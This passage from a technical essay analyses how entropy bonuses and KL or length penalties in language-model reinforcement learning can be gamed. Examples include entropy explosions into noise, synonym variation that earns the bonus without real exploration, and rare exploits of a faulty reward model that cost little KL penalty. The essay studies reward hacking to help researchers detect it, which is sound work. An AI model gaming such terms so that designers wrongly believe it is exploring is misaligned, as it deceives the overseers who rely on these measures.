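With a clipped Gaussian policy, the bonus grows with ln σ while the task reward is bounded, so a wide enough policy always scores higher. A smaller coefficient raises the width at which this becomes a problem. In the earlier example, where only actions inside the bounds earned a reward, the bonus became stronger than the reward beyond a width of about 80 at β = 0.01. At β = 0.001, the threshold is about 800. A policy that starts narrow may never become that wide, so a small weight can be safe in practice.

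But even with a smaller weight, the bonus still measures the entropy of the actions before clipping, rather than the variety of the actions the machine executes. Once σ exceeds roughly 0.7, widening the bell curve makes the executed actions less varied, while the measured entropy keeps rising. Manheim and Garrabrant would classify this as an extremal failure caused by a change of regime. One of their examples is an instrument that gives wrong wind readings above its design limit.

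Changing the measure addressed the problem more directly. When He and colleagues measured entropy after the squeeze, their walking policy gave far fewer extreme commands. But return didn't reliably improve, so even the corrected entropy was an imperfect proxy for useful exploration.

Synonyms are a clearer case of a wrong proxy. An even split between "so" and "thus" collects the bonus and costs no reward at any β. Suppose the designer wants the model to keep using both methods from the earlier example, which succeed 90 and 50 per cent of the time. To give the weaker method 30 per cent of the attempts, the exponential rule requires

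β = (0.9 − 0.5) / ln(0.7/0.3) ≈ 0.47

In the earlier 1,000-token example with summed entropies, noise scores higher than correct answers once β exceeds about 0.00009. The coefficient that would preserve the second method is about 5,000 times that threshold. Averaging the entropies over the answer multiplies both the threshold and the coefficient by 1,000, so their ratio stays the same.

The calculation assumes that one bad token ruins an answer. If models can often recover from bad tokens, the gap is smaller, but it would have to be thousands of times smaller for any coefficient to work.

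### The explosion at β = 0.005

The model whose output became random is the hardest case to diagnose because the answer depends on a detail of the loss function. Jiang and colleagues' objective is the usual reward part plus β times the average entropy of the tokens in an answer. They don't compare the total scores of a random policy and a competent one, so the comparison below is a separate calculation based on their formulas and accuracy figures.

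First, suppose that the objective is expected reward plus 0.005 times the average entropy per token. A policy that picks every token uniformly has an entropy of about 11.9 nats per token, so it earns a bonus of about 0.06 and almost no reward. Before training, the model was right on 21.3 per cent of single attempts, averaged over the five benchmarks, so it scored at least 0.21, more than three times the uniform policy's score. If this was the objective, the optimiser failed, because training lowered it.

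Suppose the algorithm also divides the reward part by the answer's length. The objective then ranks policies by expected reward plus β times the sum of the entropies, as in the earlier GRPO calculation. The table compares the two versions for 1,000-token answers, assuming that a model writing sensible text has an average entropy of 0.3 nats.

| Policy | Reward plus average entropy | Reward also divided by length (total × 1,000) |
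|---|---|---|
| Uniform noise | 0.06 | 60 |
| Untrained model, 21.3% correct | 0.21 | 1.7 |
| Perfect model | 1.00 | 2.5 |

In the second version, noise scores higher than even a perfect model on any answer longer than about 17 tokens. Training that ended in noise would then have correctly optimized its objective, and the weight on the entropy bonus would have been far too large.

The paper's formulas support the first version. The method builds on Dr.GRPO, a variant of GRPO that doesn't divide by length or by the standard deviation of the rewards. Adding an averaged entropy bonus makes the objective expected reward plus average entropy. But the code is based on verl, and the paper doesn't establish that it normalises the reward and entropy terms exactly as the formulas do.

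The explosion within 40 steps is much easier to explain if both the reward and the entropy are divided by length than if only the entropy is. For a token with a probability of 0.99, where a mistake would reduce the model's chance of success from 21.3 per cent to zero, dividing only the entropy makes the reward's push on the token's score about 2,600 times as strong as the bonus's. If both are divided, the reward's push is only 2.6 times as strong, and the bonus would outweigh it at the many tokens where a mistake matters less.

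The bonus could conceivably outweigh the reward in the first case, because the clipping limit restrains the reward's updates but not a separate entropy term. The algorithm also estimates the reward gradient from a few sampled answers, which makes it noisy, whereas it can calculate the entropy at each position exactly. These effects favour the bonus, but they probably couldn't make up a factor of 2,600.

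The accuracy figure is also only a rough guide. Jiang and colleagues measured it on benchmark questions at a sampling temperature of 0.6, but trained on different questions at a temperature of 1, which usually produces more errors. If accuracy during training were below about 6 per cent, noise would score higher in the first version.

On individual questions, accuracy can easily be that low. The untrained model averaged 3.8 per cent on AIME 2025, and a perfect optimiser would write noise for any question it had no better way of solving. Some of the published gibberish comes from AIME 2025, so it doesn't prove that the optimiser failed. The poor validation results are better evidence of failure, because the validation set also included MATH-500, where the untrained model was right 46.4 per cent of the time.

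We can't choose firmly between optimiser failure and a bad weight as the explanation without knowing how the code normalised the loss. A coefficient of 0.001 didn't cause an explosion, so a lower weight would have prevented this one. But the run with that coefficient was hardly more accurate than the one without a bonus, so preventing the noise didn't produce much exploration.

### Different questions, different evidence

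"Badly weighted" describes how the objective ranks policies, while "Goodhart's law" describes how entropy relates to what the designer wanted. Both descriptions can apply to the same run. In the synonym example, a random policy scores highest when β is large, and even a small β rewards useless variety.

To find out whether training followed its objective, researchers need to compare the total score of the degenerate policy with that of a better one, such as an earlier checkpoint, using the same normalisation as the training code. If the total fell while entropy rose, the optimiser failed, but if the total rose, the objective favoured the change. Separate curves for reward and entropy aren't enough, because the total depends on how the code adds them together.

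Researchers can test whether the weight was the problem by training with several coefficients, including zero, and measuring something closer to the target, such as pass@k or the number of states the agent reaches. Petrenko and colleagues' AppWorld results somewhat support the weighting view, since an adaptive coefficient alone brought the plain bonus close to REPO-R.

Testing entropy as a proxy for exploration requires comparing the two directly. On AMC 2023, Yao and colleagues' two models differed greatly in token entropy but hardly at all in answer entropy. Both had trained with the same entropy coefficient, β, so a difference in weight can't explain the gap between the two measures. Experiments can also keep β fixed and change which kind of entropy the bonus rewards.

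## What the case suggests about more capable learners

Designers add many secondary terms to training objectives, such as a penalty for long answers or for moving away from the starting model. Each stands in for something harder to measure, as entropy does for exploration, so each may be gamed in the same way. Training satisfies a term in whatever way sacrifices the least reward, and a more capable learner has more ways available. It should therefore be able to game the term while losing less reward, and the designer should find this harder to notice.

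The earlier cases support the claim that training can satisfy a term of the objective in an unintended way. They involve small networks and fairly small language models, so they are much weaker evidence that the problem grows with capability.

### Entropy at no cost

Suppose a language model knows a correct 1,000-token answer to a question, and at 100 positions it could use any of 20 equivalent wordings. If it chooses evenly among them, the answer gains

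100 × ln 20 ≈ 300 nats

or 0.3 nats per token. The model can now write about 10^130 different texts, all with the same argument and the same final answer.

That is a lot of entropy for language-model training. One of Shen's controllers was designed to keep the average between 0.15 and 0.24 nats per token. Variation in wording alone would push the average above that range, and the controller would start to lower β. Twenty wordings per position may be an overestimate, but four equivalent wordings at every fifth position would yield almost as much entropy, 0.28 nats per token. In the answers that Wang, Yu and colleagues examined, a fifth of the positions already had more than 0.672 nats, which is about half the entropy of an even four-way choice.

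Whether the policy can add this entropy without making its answers worse depends on how well it distinguishes interchangeable words from those that aren't. The table compares three policies, assuming that one wrong token ruins the answer and that the policies make no other mistakes.

| Source of the entropy | Entropy per token (nats) | Chance of a correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| A random token from the whole vocabulary 1.8% of the time | 0.30 | About 1 in 57 million |
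| An even choice among 20 words at 100 positions, with one wrong word in each set | 0.30 | 0.6% |
| An even choice among the 19 right words at each of those positions | 0.29 | 100% |

A designer would notice the first policy at once. The second has a far better model of the language but still loses almost all its reward. The third excludes the incorrect words, which lowers the entropy by less than 2 per cent and recovers the whole reward.

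A learner can move from the second policy to the third without understanding its objective. Answers that contain a wrong word fail, so the task reward makes those words less likely, while the bonus keeps the other 19 equally likely. But fewer than 5 per cent of the second policy's groups of eight answers would contain a success to learn from. A model that could already tell the words apart would reach the third policy much sooner, so capability could make the bonus easier to collect.

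The third policy would pass most of the checks described earlier, because its accuracy is high and its wordings probably lie inside the original model's nucleus. Setting β to zero in one branch would expose it, since entropy would fall without any loss of performance. The harm is that the designer sees steady entropy and believes the model is still exploring, when it may have settled on one method for each question.

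### Looking for it in trained models

No published experiment seems to have shown an entropy bonus raising token entropy while accuracy did not fall and the model used no more methods than before. Several experiments cover part of this.

In *The Illusion of Diversity*, Fu, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained two reasoning models on mathematics, with and without a plain entropy bonus at β = 0.001. The bonus kept token entropy higher than under ordinary GRPO. The table shows average results across six problem sets, in per cent.

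| Model size and measure | GRPO | GRPO with plain bonus |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters, single answer | 48.4 | 48.7 |
| 1.5 billion parameters, solved within 32 attempts | 70.1 | 69.5 |
| 7 billion parameters, single answer | 58.9 | 59.2 |
| 7 billion parameters, solved within 32 attempts | 77.2 | 76.9 |

Single-answer accuracy under GRPO varied by about half a point between training runs, so the bonus made no clear difference to it. This is consistent with the bonus adding entropy that doesn't hurt performance. However, Fu and colleagues did not count the methods used in the run with the bonus. They found that correct answers could account for a smaller share of the total entropy late in that run, so part of the added randomness probably went into wrong answers.

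*DyJR* (2026) reports a similar null result. GRPO averaged 29.7 per cent accuracy with a standard bonus and 29.8 without it. The paper gives no count of methods for the bonus run either.

*Emergent Hierarchical Reasoning in LLMs through Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a third experiment, which added an entropy bonus on all tokens when training Qwen2.5-7B. Token entropy rose, but accuracy on held-out questions stagnated and answers grew steadily longer. The model scored 57.4 per cent on MATH-500, compared with 77.6 without the bonus and 55.6 before any training. The bonus also lowered scores on four other problem sets, by 0.3 to 3.7 points, but raised the score on AMC 2023 by 3.6 points. The paper attributes the result to unproductive verbosity in tokens that don't affect the plan of the solution. This fits the idea that the bonus encourages variety in wording, but a designer would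 have seen the loss in accuracy.

Jin and colleagues measured variety in the text itself. They trained with entropy coefficients from −0.001 to 0.002 and counted distinct five-token sequences in the answers. This measure followed entropy closely, with an average rank correlation of 0.88, but synonyms would produce the same pattern. If the 100 free positions in the earlier example are evenly spaced, half of all five-token sequences contain one of them, so two answers with identical reasoning would share only about 53 per cent of their sequences.

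*DyJR* contains a better design for the test, although the design was meant for another purpose. The researchers taught a model five ways of writing database queries, each with its own opening phrase, then counted how many appeared among 32 responses to each question. All five appeared for about 80 per cent of questions before reinforcement learning, but only one appeared for 95 per cent of questions after GRPO. With the paper's own method, which keeps recent high-quality answers and penalises the policy for drifting from them, at least two ways appeared for 89 per cent of questions.

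Repeating the experiment with a plain entropy bonus would be informative. If token entropy stayed high while the count fell to one, the bonus would be preserving variety in wording but not in method. Someone would also have to read the reasoning after each opening phrase, since a policy could vary the phrase and then write the same solution every time.

### Paying for variety among correct answers

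An obvious response is to stop paying for entropy in wrong answers. Fu and colleagues do this with what they call effective entropy:

effective entropy = −Σ r(o) π(o) ln π(o)

The sum runs over complete answers o, and r(o) is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong. Gibberish gets no reward, which removes the loophole behind the entropy explosions, provided the program that checks answers is reliable. The formula still fully rewards the use of synonyms in correct answers.

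Fu and colleagues prove that, for β up to 1, the best policy gives every correct text the same probability. Suppose a question has two methods that always work. The longer one has 100 places where any of 20 wordings is correct, and the shorter one has 50. The longer method then has 20^50 times as many correct texts, so a policy that perfectly maximised this measure of diversity would use the shorter method only about once in 10^65 attempts.

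(A plain entropy reward without discounting has the same effect on two equally successful methods at any β above zero. An entropy loss term does not, because it gives no credit at the start of an answer for variety later on.)

The trained models did not behave like this. Fu and colleagues compared two 7-billion-parameter models, one trained with effective entropy and one without, on the 441 MATH-500 problems for which each model produced at least eight correct answers. They compared eight correct answers per model on each problem, so that a model could not show more methods merely by having more correct answers. A program grouped the solutions by strategy, and the researchers had checked its groupings against human judgements.

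The model trained with effective entropy used an average of 2.68 strategies per problem and the other used 2.31, a difference of 0.37 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.24 to 0.50). Matching the solutions for length reduced the difference only slightly, to 0.34. Accuracy on single answers also rose by about two points at both model sizes, in each of three pairs of runs. Some of that gain came from giving correct answers extra credit, since a version that did so regardless of how likely each answer was achieved a little under half of it.

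Synonyms alone could have satisfied the entropy term, but training also produced some new methods. The coefficient was small, at 0.0001, and training stopped long before the optimum. A better optimiser could move the result towards the single wordy method, which is the outcome feared from more capable learners. Fu and colleagues' experiments went up to 7 billion parameters, and they list larger models as future work.

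*Differential Smoothing Mitigates Sharpening and Improves LLM Reasoning* (2025) gives another reason not to assume that entropy bonuses always do harm. In its experiments, an entropy bonus improved results on Countdown but worsened them on MATH-500. The paper attributes the difference to the number of distinct correct solutions per problem, which is high in Countdown because many different equations can reach the same target. When a problem has many right answers, an entropy bonus can do little harm and still be useful.

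### Does the problem grow with capability?

Evidence from other proxy rewards suggests that greater capability can make gaming worse. Experiments published in 2022 varied the size of the agent's network, how finely it could choose its actions, how noisy its observations were and how long it trained. More capable agents often earned more of the proxy reward and less of the true reward. Sometimes their behaviour changed abruptly once capability passed a threshold, a change that monitoring could miss if it relies on extrapolating from weaker versions of a system.

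Those experiments concern flaws in the main reward, not in a secondary term, but one of the four changes, giving the agent finer action choices, applies directly to entropy. If a designer lets an agent choose among 100 steering angles instead of 10, the maximum entropy doubles from 2.3 to 4.6 nats. Most neighbouring angles have nearly the same effect, so the agent can greatly increase its entropy without doing anything very different. This is a continuous version of the redundant actions that Baram and colleagues studied.

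If stronger language models can satisfy an entropy bonus more easily, the same coefficient should reduce their accuracy less. The available comparisons are weak evidence for this at best. In the earlier results at β = 0.001, the smaller Qwen models trained by Jiang and colleagues and by Huang and colleagues lost up to 1.1 points, while the larger ones gained slightly. In Fu and colleagues' experiments, both sizes gained 0.3 points.

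The differences go in the predicted direction in two of the three cases, but all three are small enough to be noise. The same pattern would also appear if the larger models responded less to the bonus.

Larger models don't seem to lose more solutions in ordinary RLVR either. Wu and colleagues measured the share of questions solved by the starting model that were still solved after training. It was 94 per cent for the first version of ProRL, which has 1.5 billion parameters, 97 and 98 per cent for two 7-billion-parameter models, and 99 per cent for two with 14 billion. These models differ in their starting points and training recipes, and most probably had no entropy bonus. The figures are therefore weak evidence about gaming, but they don't support the idea that stronger models always narrow more.

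### Other terms in the objective

The KL penalty for moving away from the starting model is another secondary term that a policy can easily satisfy. Designers use it partly to stop the policy from exploiting mistakes in the reward. But KL divergence averages over everything the policy does, so a rare but extreme change adds little to the penalty.

Suppose the starting model writes a certain flawed answer once in a billion attempts, and that a faulty reward model scores this answer at 1,000 instead of the usual 1. The policy learns to write it once in 1,000 attempts and changes nothing else. For whole answers, the divergence is

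0.001 × ln(0.001/10^−9) + 0.999 × ln 0.999 ≈ 0.013 nats

With a penalty weight of 0.1, this subtracts only 0.0013 from the reward, while the average score doubles from 1 to 2. Of every 1,000 answers, 999 are as good as before, but the doubled score reflects no improvement.

This loophole requires a reward model that makes rare, very large mistakes, the same condition under which the strong form of Goodhart's law appeared in the earlier analysis of measurement errors. If a checker can award only 0 or 1, the same change gains at most 0.001, which is less than the penalty.

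Length penalties are meant to remove padding from a model's reasoning, but they may also reduce exploration. *DLER* (2025) compares the token entropies of three 7-billion-parameter models on AIME questions. Laser-DE-L4096-7B, which others had trained for shorter reasoning, had markedly fewer high-entropy tokens than the original DeepSeek-R1 model. The paper interprets this as a loss of exploration.

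That is a side effect, and the comparison doesn't show that the model earned its length reward by dropping useful steps. The model trained with *DLER*'s own method also learned to write shorter answers, but it had slightly more high-entropy tokens than the original. Training a model to write shorter answers therefore doesn't have to reduce exploration, and the effect depends on how the designer does it.

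### Reasons for caution

Even a policy with four actions and no model of its environment can inflate its entropy, because the gradient of the bonus raises entropy directly. The failures described so far therefore aren't evidence that a learner represents its objective and looks for ways around it. But a policy doesn't need to do either to add entropy without losing reward. In the synonym example, it only has to tell equivalent words from wrong ones, which larger language models are generally better at.

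Entropy is also an unusual proxy because the algorithm can compute both it and its gradient exactly. With a human rating or a test score, the policy has to produce an exploit by chance before training can reinforce it. The entropy case is therefore a poor guide to those proxies, but a better one to KL and length penalties, which the algorithm also calculates from the policy's probabilities or its text.

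Computing entropy exactly doesn't help a designer measure exploration. Baram and colleagues' correction for redundant actions has no effect on text, where no two tokens count as equivalent. Excluding synonyms from the bonus would require a judgement about meaning, and a capable policy might exploit errors in that judgement too.

The reported entropy explosions are crude, and anyone who reads a sample from Jiang and colleagues' exploded model can see that something has gone wrong. Subtler gaming could go unnoticed, because researchers tend to investigate and publish visible failures, while a policy that raises its entropy by varying synonyms produces normal scores and readable answers. The absence of reports is therefore weak evidence against such gaming, though it doesn't show that the gaming happens. A direct test would be fairly inexpensive at the scale of the *DyJR* experiment.

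Finally, a designer can remove the entropy bonus, since it is optional. The AppWorld results suggest that other methods can do as well or better without one. Some other secondary terms are also optional. Fu and colleagues set the weight of the KL penalty to zero in all their runs and relied on clipping to limit the updates.

Removing the entropy bonus is less of a safeguard when the behaviour continues afterwards, as it did for the robot that stayed in the splits. The designer also needs a reason to try removing it. Falling accuracy or unreadable text provides one, but if the model earns the bonus without making anything worse, the designer has no such reason to test a run without it.
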